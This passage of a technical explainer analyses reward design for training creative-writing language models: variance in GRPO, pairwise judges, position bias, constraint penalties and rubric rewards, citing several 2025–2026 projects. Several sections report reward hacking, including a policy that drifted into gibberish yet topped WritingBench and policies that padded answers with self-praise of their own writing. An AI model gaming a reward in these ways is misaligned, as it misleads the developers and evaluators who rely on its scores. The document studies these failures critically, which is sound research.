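By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't be larger than the standard deviation of the scores times a factor that depends only on the policy:

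$$\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k}\right| \le \text{std}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y)}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^2\right]}.$$

When a reward model's scores hardly vary, the gradient must be small, even if the model ranks every draft correctly. This variation is measured across the policy's own drafts, so a reward model that works well for training one policy may work badly for another.

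Suppose two judges score the same four stories. One gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the other gives them 6.97, 6.99, 7.01 and 7.03. Both judges rank all six pairs the same way, so they have the same accuracy.

| Judge | Scores | Advantages without division | Advantages with GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 4, 6, 8, 10 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Narrow | 6.97, 6.99, 7.01, 7.03 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
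| Lopsided | 1, 9.8, 9.9, 10 | −6.7, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | −1.73, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 |

Without division, the narrow judge's gradient is 100 times smaller than the wide judge's. A KL penalty also changes the final policy. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the narrow judge multiplies the odds of the top story over the bottom one by only 1.8, compared with about $10^{26}$ under the wide judge.

If the narrow judge's scores are this close on every prompt, the developer can simply multiply them all by 100, and common optimisers such as Adam largely correct for the size of the gradient anyway. A judge that spreads its scores widely on comic prompts and narrowly on elegies is harder to correct, because the policy will learn mostly from the comic prompts.

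Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both kinds of prompt get a full-sized update. This removes much, but not all, of the problem that Razin and colleagues describe. The lopsided judge in the table ranks the stories in the same order as the others, but training on its scores mainly teaches the policy to avoid the worst one. Division also magnifies any noise in the narrow judge's scores.

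A standard accuracy test is unlikely to reveal such noise, because its pairs are too easy. Ying and colleagues required the texts in each pair to differ by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3, and their texts came from 20 models. Drafts from a single policy are likely to be much closer in quality. A developer would learn more by having people compare drafts from the policy and checking how widely the judge's scores vary across them.

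### When readers disagree with each other

The 56.4% in the LitBench reader study counts individual votes, whereas the 78% compares the judge with vote totals, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The judge would score about 56% if readers split 56 to 44 on every pair and it always picked the majority's favourite, which is the best any judge could do. It would score the same if readers were unanimous on every pair and it was wrong on 44% of them. The result for each pair is also imprecise, because each pair had only 10 to 13 readers, and 12 readers give a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

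Disagreement among readers limits how accurate any judge can be. If 60% of all readers prefer text A, a random panel of three will have a majority for A only 65% of the time, so a judge that always picked the text most readers prefer would score just 65% on such pairs. At a 75–25 split, it would score 84%. Reader disagreement can't explain the scalar models' low scores on WritingPreferenceBench, though, because another judge reached 82% on the same English labels.

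Experts agree closely when they rank prose and poetry, according to 1982 psychological research by Amabile that Fein and colleagues cite, so literary taste is not arbitrary. The difficulty comes from combining the judgements of groups with different tastes. Suppose 60% of readers always prefer a witty story and 40% always prefer a quiet one. A judge that always picks the witty story agrees with the majority on every pair, and a policy trained on it may stop writing quiet stories. Accuracy counts only which text the judge picks, so it can't distinguish this judge from one that favours the witty story only narrowly.

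Sometimes no set of scores can match what readers want. Suppose the drafts for the piano prompt are a farce, an elegy and a ghost story, and the readers fall into three equal groups.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Farce | Elegy | Ghost story |
| Group 2 | Elegy | Ghost story | Farce |
| Group 3 | Ghost story | Farce | Elegy |

Two-thirds of readers might prefer a farce to an elegy, two-thirds the elegy to a ghost story, and two-thirds the ghost story to the farce. A scalar reward model must rank the three in a single order, so it can match the majority on at most two of the three pairs, while a pairwise judge can match it on all three. But if each draft's reward is its share of wins, as in the method of Ou and colleagues, all three score one half, so their advantages are zero and the update favours none of them.

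## Training runs that reward the better of two drafts

A pairwise judge compares two drafts each time it gives a reward, while a scalar reward model scores each draft alone. If two stories for the piano prompt are both about a hidden letter, and one gives the secret away in its first paragraph, a judge that reads them separately might give each an 8. The difference is hard to miss when the stories are read side by side. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniCreative* that an absolute score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed text to measure it against.

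If every draft gets the same score, GRPO has no signal to learn from. A judge that must pick the better of two drafts still provides one, but it is useful only if the judge is right more often than not when the drafts are close in quality.

The judge also needs a second text. Developers have used either another draft from the same group or a text that a stronger model wrote beforehand.

### How Writing-Zero trained its judge

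Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, built both their judge and their writer on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B-Base, mainly with Chinese data. The judge receives a prompt and two texts. It starts from four general principles (following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness) and adds others to suit the prompt. It then critiques both texts before scoring each from 0 to 10.

The training pairs came from an in-house collection of 200,000 preferences, about 30,000 of them on writing. The researchers trained a scalar reward model on the whole collection, used it to score the writing pairs, and kept about 10,000 in which the preferred text scored high and far above the other. So the pairwise judge learned mostly from pairs that the scalar model could already rank easily.

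To give the judge examples to imitate, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 of these pairs in both orders. Claude gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60% of the time, a tendency known as position bias. The researchers kept only the pairs on which Claude agreed with the human label in both orders, which was half of them. Random verdicts would have agreed in both orders on a quarter. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to Gemini 2.5 Pro on more than 4,000 pairs of stories labelled by professional screenwriters, and only about 1,400 passed.

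The judge was then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. It received a reward of 1 for giving the preferred text the higher score and −1 for the reverse. If the verdict was correct but the gap was under 2 points, the reward was proportionally smaller, so scores of 7.0 and 6.5 gave a reward of 0.25. The reward depended only on the verdict, not on the critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that judges trained this way can write critiques that are inconsistent with their verdicts.

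After the imitation stage, the judge favoured the second text, whereas Claude had favoured the first. Training on every pair in both orders brought the average share of verdicts for each position back to about 50%, but individual batches still leaned towards one position. The researchers therefore weighted each correct verdict by how rarely the judge had chosen that position in the batch. If it chose the first text 60 times in 100, correct verdicts for a first text counted 0.8 times as much and those for a second text 1.2 times. This reduced the swings between batches, but it doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts, because a judge can choose each position half the time and still reverse its verdict on a particular pair when the order changes.

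Training ended early because the program was eventually skipping more than 95% of the pairs. It skipped any pair on which the judge's attempts were all right or all wrong. The judge's accuracy had not clearly levelled off when the researchers stopped.

### One group of eight

The writer's training algorithm is Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), a variant of GRPO. For each prompt, BRPO picks one draft from the group at random, and the judge compares the other drafts with it. Each of the others gets an advantage of +1 if it wins and −1 if it doesn't. BRPO uses these values directly, without subtracting a group mean or dividing by a standard deviation as GRPO does.

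Suppose a judge consistently ranks eight stories about the piano tuner, one of which is the comparison draft. If the comparison draft ranks fourth, the three better stories get an advantage of +1 and the four worse ones get −1. If it ranks first, the other seven all get −1, and training would discourage the second-best story as strongly as the worst. BRPO discards such lopsided groups, defined as those with a mean advantage above 0.6 or below −0.6.

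Jia and colleagues don't specify the comparison draft's own advantage. The table assumes it is zero.

| Story's rank | Fourth-best story as comparison draft | Best story as comparison draft | Average over all eight choices | Average over the choices that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
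| 5 | −1 | −1 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −0.375 | −0.75 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −0.625 | −1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −0.875 | −1 |

The filter accepts only the third- to sixth-best stories as comparison drafts, so with a consistent judge it discards half of the groups. Without the filter, a story's average advantage rises evenly with its rank. With it, the two best stories get the same average advantage, and so do the two worst, so training mainly distinguishes the better half of the group from the worse half.

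BRPO limits the damage from a badly overrated draft. In a group of eight, GRPO can give a single outlier an advantage of 2.65, while BRPO never gives any draft more than 1, even an excellent one.

A real judge makes mistakes, which weaken the signal. If it picks the better draft 57.5% of the time, that draft's average advantage in a comparison is 0.575 − 0.425, or 0.15. Training therefore depends on small advantages adding up over many groups.

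### A less accurate judge and a better writer

The Writing-Zero judge was 57.5% accurate on the team's test pairs for creative and cultural writing, while the scalar reward model was 64.7% accurate. On everyday messages and social media posts, the figures were 54.8% and 62.8%. The scalar model had the advantage of training on all 200,000 pairs.

Taking the majority of eight verdicts from the pairwise judge on each creative-writing pair raised its accuracy only from 57.5% to 59.2%. If every verdict had an independent 57.5% chance of being right, the majority would have been right about 66% of the time. The judge therefore tends to repeat most of its errors, and a policy can learn to exploit these repeated errors.

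Jia and colleagues nevertheless trained a better writing model with the pairwise judge. They started from both the base model and an in-house model already trained on good examples, and compared BRPO, which used the pairwise judge, with GRPO, which used the scalar model's scores.

| Policy | WritingBench | Team's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar judge with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
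| Base model, pairwise judge with BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Supervised model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Supervised model, scalar judge with GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Supervised model, pairwise judge with BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The base model trained with the scalar judge drifted into largely unreadable gibberish, yet it received the highest WritingBench score in the table. WritingBench scores texts with a fine-tuned language model, and this result is a good reason to distrust any gain that appears only on WritingBench. The team's own 211-prompt test is also scored by a language model, but the team trained that model on human annotations of earlier answers and found that its scores closely tracked human judgements. The gibberish scored low on this test. The 3.84 and 2.83 still come from a learned judge, and human readers did not formally evaluate either policy.

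One problem with the scalar-trained policy was the length of its responses, which averaged 1,872, compared with 1,292 for Writing-Zero (the paper doesn't specify whether these are tokens or characters). Appended passages explaining or praising the response averaged 417 of that length, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero and 125 for the supervised model. These passages account for more than half of the difference in length between the scalar-trained policy and Writing-Zero.

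In one sample, the two policies that started from the supervised model were asked for a message to a heartbroken friend that uses food as a metaphor. The scalar-trained policy added an analysis of its metaphors and of the message's emotional intelligence, whereas Writing-R1 wrote only the message. But when asked for a farewell card to a cat of 15 years, Writing-R1 followed its poem with five numbered notes on the design, so the habit of commenting on its own writing had weakened but not disappeared. The judge's written principles may also explain some of the improvement, since the one on relevance deducts points for unnecessary information.

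Human readers compared Writing-R1 with two other models on 166 items.

| Writing-R1 compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 47 | 106 | 13 |
| Supervised model, scalar judge with GRPO | 28 | 120 | 18 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved on the supervised model, since 47 wins to 13 losses is far too uneven to be luck. The evidence that the pairwise method beat the scalar one is much weaker. Readers called nearly three-quarters of those items a tie, and the rest favored the pairwise method 28 to 18. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant.

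The experiment also changed both the judge and the algorithm. BRPO's cap on advantages and its filter might have prevented the collapse with either judge. BRPO can also use a scalar judge, by giving +1 to every draft that the judge scores higher than the comparison draft. Jia and colleagues don't report such a run, which would have separated the two explanations.

### Comparing drafts with texts by stronger models

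Lei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Writing-RL*, come closer to isolating the effect of the comparison. They trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that had already learned long-form writing from examples, and compared each draft with a text written before this training began. They call these texts "references", but they are texts for the policy to beat rather than reference answers.

Their method begins by choosing prompts. The starting model and four stronger models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) each answer every prompt, and a language model scores the answers. The margin between the best score among the stronger models and the starting model's score indicates how much the starting model could still learn from the prompt. If the best of the stronger models scores 92 and the starting model scores 78, the margin is 14. The researchers drop prompts on which all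 four stronger models do badly and keep those with the largest margins.

Choosing prompts with large margins is different from choosing prompts on which the starting model scores low. A low score may mean that the prompt is bad, whereas a large margin shows that some model could answer it well. In the team's test, a policy trained on all the prompts scored 85.9 on WritingBench, one trained on the hardest prompts scored 86.3, and one trained on the prompts with the largest margins scored 87.0.

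During training, Qwen-Plus compares each draft with the current comparison text for that prompt and gives a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The comparison texts are ranked from worst to best and include the starting model's own answer so that early wins are possible. After a single win, Qwen-Plus compares the next draft for that prompt with the next text up the ranking. It never returns to a lower-ranked text, so a lucky verdict can leave the policy with a text that it can't yet beat.

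The policy's draft always appears second. Language-model judges usually favour the first text, so Lei and colleagues intended this order as a handicap that would push the policy to write better. It also halves the number of judgements, because the judge compares each pair in only one order. Since all drafts for a prompt face the same bias, much of it should cancel when training compares their rewards. But the order is a handicap only if the judge favours the first text. The Writing-Zero judge favoured the second text after its imitation stage, and such a judge would give the policy's draft an advantage.

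The team also compared several kinds of reward, starting from the same Qwen2.5-7B writer. In these runs the comparison texts stayed fixed throughout training.

| Reward | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| A score for each draft alone | 84.50 |
| Comparison with texts the model itself had written | 86.80 |
| Comparison with Qwen-Plus's texts | 86.98 |
| Comparison with DeepSeek-R1's texts | 86.15 |
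| Comparison with the best text for each prompt | 82.51 |

Pairwise judging gained about 3.3 points, while scoring drafts alone gained 0.8. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing drafts, rather than from seeing a stronger model's text, which might teach the judge what to look for, because the policy did almost as well when the comparison texts were its own. This is the best evidence for pairwise rewards in any of these projects. However, all the scores come from the benchmark that rewarded gibberish, and the repeated measurements covered only the evaluation, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

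Lei and colleagues conclude that weak comparison texts stop progress because the policy soon beats them all, but in the table the loss from weak texts is only 0.18 points, which is within measurement error. Texts that were too strong did far more harm and left the policy below where it started. When nearly every draft loses, nearly every reward is 0, and the rare wins are as likely to be the judge's mistakes as real improvements.

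The complete method, including the ladder, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on three writing benchmarks from 82.2 to 84.5. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 84.0 to 87.3, and its score on the creative writing benchmark from 77.7 to 82.7. Further imitation of the comparison texts brought no clear gain. The ladder added about a point over training on the same prompts without a schedule. Averages were nearly the same with GRPO as with PPO, and with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge instead of Qwen-Plus.

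Human judgments support the main result. Qwen-Plus agreed with the majority of five annotators on 75% of 300 pairs. Annotators also compared the trained models with their strongest supervised competitors on 100 prompts and preferred the trained models by 26 percentage points in one model family and 20 in the other. The standard error of each margin is at most 10 points, so even the smaller margin is probably not due to chance. Annotators did not compare policies trained on pairwise rewards with policies trained on single-draft rewards, so their judgments support the method as a whole, and only the benchmark provides evidence about the pairwise reward itself.

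One of the team's examples shows the change in style. Asked for a poem on desolation and hope, the original instruction-tuned model ends with a refrain that calls the land an emblem of humanity, society and the future. The trained model instead turns abandoned oil tanks into whale vertebrae. Many readers would prefer that image, but language-model judges may overrate ornate images like it.

### Writing new criteria for every prompt

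In *UniCreative*, a critic model writes five criteria for each prompt before any judging. For a blessing at a friend's daughter's wedding, the criteria were emotional resonance, originality, concision, cultural fit and beauty of language. For a novel, they would cover plot and character instead. The judge then reads the prompt, the criteria and two drafts, and outputs only the winner's label.

Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 43,000 LitBench pairs and 6,000 pairs of short Chinese greetings, swapping the order of the texts half the time to counter position bias. It scored 80.7% on LitBench, slightly above the 78% scored by the best judges Fein and colleagues trained. Wei and colleagues describe their LitBench figures as agreement with commercial language models. But their figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 match the accuracies that Fein and colleagues measured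 against Reddit votes, so the 80.7% probably also measures agreement with those votes.

Each draft in a group of six gets its own comparison draft, picked at random from the other five. The reward is 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. Rewards therefore depend partly on luck, because a good draft may face the best of the group while a mediocre one faces the worst. Even with a judge that never errs, there is a 16% chance that the fourth-best draft wins while the third-best loses. BRPO avoids this problem by using the same comparison draft for the whole group, so with a consistent judge, a worse draft can't win while a better one loses.

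The total reward also includes penalties for the wrong length and for breaking a rule about outlines. The policy must write an outline before a long text and must not write one before a short text. Breaking this rule subtracts 5 points from the reward, so a long story that wins its comparison but has no outline scores −3, below a losing story with an outline, which scores −2. The judge's input does not include the outline.

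Training directly rewards the policy's decision about when to plan, and its instructions state the rule, though Wei and colleagues describe this ability as emergent. On a test of the decision, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 74.5% to 91.4%, while the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 64.7% to 56.8%.

| Model | WritingBench before | WritingBench after | Greetings rated excellent before | Greetings rated excellent after |
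|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.1 | 73.7 | 64.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4 | 77.4 | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 82.4 | 68.0% | 93.6% |

These gains came without a supervised stage for writing, so developers did not have to collect good examples. However, the policies began as Qwen3's "Thinking" models, which had already undergone extensive post-training, whereas Writing-Zero started from a base model.

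Language models produced all the scores in the table, and the preprint reports no human evaluation of the trained models. It also has no training run in which the judge scores each draft separately, so it doesn't test whether pairwise rewards help, though the results are consistent with a benefit.

The reward curve is weaker evidence than it appears. Wei and colleagues cite the rising average reward, which reached about 0.3 for the two larger models, as their strongest evidence that the algorithm works. But when a policy's drafts compete only with each other, wins and losses should balance, and the penalties can only lower the total. If the curve plots the reward as they define it, the judge must have chosen the draft being scored at least 57.5% of the time to produce an average of 0.3. The most likely explanation is position bias, because the formula always lists that draft first.

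### The cost of a comparison

Comparing every draft with every other would make rewards depend less on chance pairings. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on long-form generation, uses this scheme as a baseline, with each draft's share of wins as its reward. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

| Method | Judgements for eight drafts | Judgements for sixteen drafts |
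|---|---|---|
| Score each draft alone | 8 | 16 |
| One shared comparison draft, as in BRPO | 7 | 15 |
| A comparison text for each draft, as in Writing-RL and UniCreative | 8 | 16 |
| Every pair | 28 | 120 |
| Every pair in both orders | 56 | 240 |

Pairwise judging takes more compute than these counts suggest, because a judge such as the one in Writing-Zero reads two drafts and writes at length before scoring them. Discarded groups also use compute. With eight drafts per group, the BRPO filter rejects half of all groups if the judge is perfectly consistent, and about an eighth if it guesses at random.

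The costs are manageable for a small model. Lei and colleagues spent about $54 on judging in each run, which took 24 hours on eight GPUs. They also spent $609 beforehand to generate the comparison texts, which later runs can reuse.

### Ties, weak groups and circular preferences

BRPO treats a tie as a loss. If 10% of comparisons end in a tie, the average advantage is −0.1 instead of zero. This would only add noise if the shift were equal for every draft, but some drafts tie more often than others. Six stories about nearly the same love letter may all tie with a seventh, and all six get −1, however good they are. This could discourage repetition, but it also punishes a good story for resembling another good one. Writing-RL avoids the problem by giving half a point for a tie. The UniCreative judge has to pick a winner even when it finds no difference.

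Forced choices exaggerate small differences. If 52% of readers prefer one story to another and the judge always picks the majority's favorite, that story gets +1 every time. If the judge instead picked it 52% of the time, as readers do, it would average only 0.04.

Using more than one vote can make the training signal worse, because BRPO gives a draft +1 only if it wins every vote and −1 otherwise. With two votes and two equally good drafts, a judge that guesses at random gives +1 a quarter of the time, for an average advantage of −0.5. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a split vote should count as 0 instead. In their run, using two votes raised Writing-Zero's score on their test only from 3.84 to 3.86.

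A comparison also doesn't measure whether either draft is good. If all eight stories are dreadful, the better ones still get +1. GRPO has the same weakness, but with a scalar judge a developer can at least check the raw scores. When drafts are compared with each other, the average reward stays near zero whether the writing gets better or worse. Jia and colleagues tracked their run with a separate reward model for this reason. Comparison texts from outside the policy give a more stable standard. Jia and colleagues considered using the best draft from an earlier round but decided against it, because a policy that improves quickly soon surpasses that draft.

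Circular preferences are harder to repair. Suppose again that most readers prefer farces to elegies, elegies to ghost stories and ghost stories to farces, and that the judge always picks the draft most readers would prefer. If the policy currently writes 80% farces and 10% of each of the others, a randomly chosen comparison draft is usually a farce. Ghost stories beat farces, so their average advantage is 0.7, while elegies lose to farces and have an average advantage of −0.7. Training therefore produces more ghost stories. Once ghost stories dominate, elegies begin to win, and once elegies dominate, farces win again.

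The policy can go round this cycle indefinitely, and the judge will rate every step as an improvement. Comparing every draft with one fixed text prevents this, but the arbitrary choice of text then determines what the policy learns to write. If the text is a farce, for example, the policy learns to write ghost stories. None of these projects measured how often a judge's preferences among stories form such cycles.

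## Training runs that combine several reward signals

Anyone can check some of a prompt's requirements without literary judgement, such as a word limit, a required opening sentence or a ban on dialogue. Developers can therefore score these separately and leave the learned judge to assess the rest. GRPO still needs one number per draft, so the way developers combine the scores affects which drafts training reinforces.

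### Four drafts and a word limit

Suppose the piano prompt now sets a limit of 300 words, and the policy writes four drafts. A is dull but short enough. B is by far the best written but runs to 900 words. C and D are weak and too long. The last four columns of the table give each draft's GRPO advantage under four ways of combining the writing score with the limit.

| Draft | Writing score | Within limit | Writing score only | Fixed average | Averaged advantages | RLMR |
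|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Yes | 0 | 1.49 | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| B | 9 | No | 1.57 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| C | 4 | No | −0.39 | −0.70 | −0.48 | −0.67 |
| D | 2 | No | −1.18 | −1.09 | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The fixed average is the mean of the writing score divided by 10 and the pass/fail result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. B gets a positive advantage even though it breaks the limit, because C and D also break it and are worse written. Training would therefore make a 900-word answer to a prompt with a 300-word limit more likely.

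With equal weights, a draft that breaks the rules can't score higher than one that follows them. With 80% of the weight on writing, draft B, which breaks the rules, would score 0.72, while draft A, which follows them, would score 0.60.

The third method computes a GRPO advantage for each reward separately and then averages the advantages. This stops a reward with a wide spread from outweighing one with a narrow spread, but B's advantage is still positive.

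### How RLMR sets its penalty

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward model that scores the writing with a verifier that checks whether each draft meets all the constraints. Within a group, every draft that fails the check loses the same number of points, δ. *RLMR* sets δ separately for each group so that even the best failing draft ends up below the group's mean.

Let $n$ be the number of drafts, $k$ the number that fail, $r_i$ the original scores and $r_{\max}$ the highest score among the failures. After the penalty, the group's mean is $(\sum r_i - k\delta)/n$. The best failing draft must be at least a margin γ below it:

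$$r_{\max} - \delta \le \frac{\sum r_i - k\delta}{n} - \gamma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{n(r_{\max} + \gamma) - \sum r_i}{n - k}.$$

With γ = 0.5, the value Liao and colleagues generally use, the penalty for the four drafts is 18 points. B's score falls from 9 to −9, half a point below the new mean of −8.5.

The rule stops training from reinforcing B but barely discourages it, because the large penalty also widens the spread of the scores. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, B's half-point shortfall becomes an advantage of only −0.06.

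The rule also doesn't guarantee that a draft that follows the instructions beats one that doesn't. In an example from Liao and colleagues with γ = 1, three drafts score 8, 8 and 3, and only the second breaks a constraint. The 4-point penalty lowers its score to 4, which still beats the third draft. The fixed average would have ranked the second draft last.

When every draft fails, $n - k$ is zero and no penalty works. The program discards these groups, along with those in which all the scores are very high or very low, and samples new prompts instead.

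### What the verifier and the writing judge each contributed

The RLMR verifier is a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, that turns the prompt into a checklist and checks the draft against it. A draft passes only if it meets every item, because Liao and colleagues consider partial compliance in creative writing equivalent to failure. The writing reward model was trained on 200,000 human comparisons.

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,739 prompts with each reward signal alone and with both together. Claude 4 Sonnet scored the results on WritingBench. On WriteEval, the team's own set of 890 Chinese prompts, Claude 4 Opus compared each answer with the one human experts had picked as the best from six strong models. ComplexBench and IFEval tested how well the trained models followed instructions.

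| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval wins | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Verifier only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed average | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR, without discarding groups | 7.34 | 9.3% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The improvement in writing clearly came from the learned judge, since training on the verifier alone made the writing worse. The verifier's effect on instruction following is less clear. Training on it alone raised the ComplexBench score by 9 points but slightly lowered the IFEval score. ComplexBench is scored with questions about each part of the task, much like the verifier's checklist, while IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as word counts and keywords. Part of the ComplexBench gain may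 therefore come from the similarity between the test and the training reward.

RLMR beat the fixed average by 0.80 points on WritingBench, but by only 0.21 when it didn't discard groups. Liao and colleagues don't say whether the fixed-average run also discarded groups. If it didn't, most of RLMR's lead in writing came from choosing better groups to learn from, and the new penalty mainly helped with following instructions.

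The policy trained on the writing score alone reached the highest reward during training, and its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Liao and colleagues call this reward hacking. The policy's WritingBench score and WriteEval win rate still rose, so the evidence for hacking is its longer answers and failure to follow instructions rather than worse prose.

RLMR also beat the fixed average on 11 of 12 measurements across three other models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-8B and a Llama-based model from DeepSeek. The exception was ComplexBench with the Llama-based model, where RLMR scored 1.6 points lower.

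In human evaluation on 200 WriteEval prompts, RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons against the policy trained on the writing score alone and 33.5% against the fixed average. Ties count separately, so a method can lead while winning fewer than half of its comparisons. Liao and colleagues describe both results as significant advantages. In the abstract, they instead report a 72.75% win rate in expert comparisons, which they don't explain in the results section.

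The verifier can miss flaws that no constraint forbids. In one published example, the prompt asks for a doctor's reply to a grateful patient and specifies the exact first and last sentences of the letter's body. The policy trained on the writing score left out the required first sentence. RLMR's letter includes both sentences but ends with a comment that the letter is "full of warmth and care", which no constraint forbade. It received 4 points, the highest score of the three. The same kind of self-praise appeared in the Writing-Zero project.

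### Separate rewards for very long texts

*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) uses separate rewards for length, writing quality and consistent formatting in very long texts. According to Liao and colleagues, it combines them by averaging their advantages. A separate length reward makes sense because a model asked for many thousands of words will often stop early, and a quality judge may not penalise that.

The training used no synthetic or annotated dataset of texts to imitate. *LongWriter-Zero* reports better results than supervised models on the WritingBench and Arena-Write benchmarks and in human evaluation. It attributes part of the improvement to a prompt that makes the model plan before writing and to further pretraining, which substantially raised the best result that reinforcement learning could reach. The final scores therefore can't show how much each reward contributed.

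*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the 32-billion-parameter LongWriter-Zero model on HelloBench, a benchmark of long-form tasks. LongWriter-Zero scored 0.713 with an average of 2,712 words. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model scored higher, at 0.733, with fewer words (1,835).

### Weighting stories by the policy's confidence

The policy's own confidence can also affect the reward. *Rewarding Creativity*, by Li and colleagues, presents RLCS, a method for training models to write stories. Its judge analyzes two stories in writing before choosing one. The judge agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 54.1% for a scalar reward model of the same size.

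As in BRPO, a draft receives +1 if it beats the comparison draft and −1 if it loses. RLCS then multiplies this reward by a weight that depends on the draft's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's word choices were. A draft counts as confident if its entropy is at or below the batch median.

| Verdict | Policy's state | Weight | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Confident | 0.5 | +0.5 |
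| Win | Uncertain | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Loss | Confident | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Loss | Uncertain | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Li and colleagues designed these weights for training the judge, where an answer is either right or wrong, and also used them for the story writer. The weights are meant to focus training on confident mistakes and on successes the model has not yet mastered. They should also slow the policy's drift towards a few safe phrasings, since they reinforce unlikely successes most.

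But the weights can penalize a winning draft. Suppose the comparison draft is the worst of eight, so the other seven all win, four of them confidently. The comparison draft gets 0, the four confident winners get 0.5 each, and the group's mean is 0.81. Because the confident winners are below the mean, training makes them less likely, even if one of them is the best story in the group.

Li and colleagues applied the method to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on 30 billion tokens of story-related text. They also added an imitation loss, which keeps rewarding the policy for reproducing excerpts from published novels. People then compared the model's stories with others on 300 prompts.

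| RLCS compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO with the scalar judge | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

In two further comparisons judged by people, the full method won 62.7% of the time against a version that used the scalar judge and 58.9% against one that weighted all drafts equally. The equal-weight run also had larger swings in reward and was occasionally unstable. The judge and the weighting therefore both seem to help. But the scalar judge was a weak baseline, right only 54.1% of the time. In the Writing-Zero project, the scalar judge was more accurate than the judge that wrote critiques, so the RLCS result is stronger evidence for using an accurate judge than for using one that writes critiques.

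### Fixing the criteria before reading the draft

A judge that chooses its criteria after reading a draft can fit them to that draft. For the same prompt, it may score an ornate story on its rich imagery and a spare one on its restraint. Both might get a 9, and GRPO would compare the two scores as if they measured the same thing.

The project page IP-GRM for Creative Writing uses the term "principle drift" for a draft influencing the principles used to judge it. Its 16-billion-parameter judge prevents this by writing the principles from the prompt alone, before it receives the draft. The judge reuses the same principles for every draft in a group, which also saves computation. The page describes an 8-billion-parameter writing model trained this way but gives no results.

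Criteria fixed in advance can fail to credit inventive fiction. For example, a policy might write the piano tuner's story as an invoice, with the discovery hidden among the charges, and no list written beforehand is likely to include a criterion for that.

Independent criteria can also be poor. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that language models' judgments barely improved when they used principles they had written themselves, but improved a lot when they used filtered principles from GPT-4o. The researchers kept only the principles that led to the known correct verdict, so this result probably overstates what a developer could achieve without those verdicts.

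### Giving the rubric to the writer as well

In Writer-R1, the policy receives the rubric with the prompt, and the judge scores the draft against the same rubric. Qwen3-32B builds each rubric by proposing 15 to 20 criteria, merging them into five to eight, and then describing several levels of performance for each. The reward is the draft's total points divided by the maximum possible.

A criterion's weight depends on how many levels it has. Each level covers two points, so a criterion with eight levels can count 1.6 times as much as one with five, whether or not it matters more to the story.

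Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 15,000 examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 other prompts. For comparison, they repeated the process with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single step.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | WritingBench | Literature and art part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Supervised, no rubric | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Supervised, single-step rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
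| Supervised and reinforcement learning, single-step rubrics | 0.766 | 0.78 |
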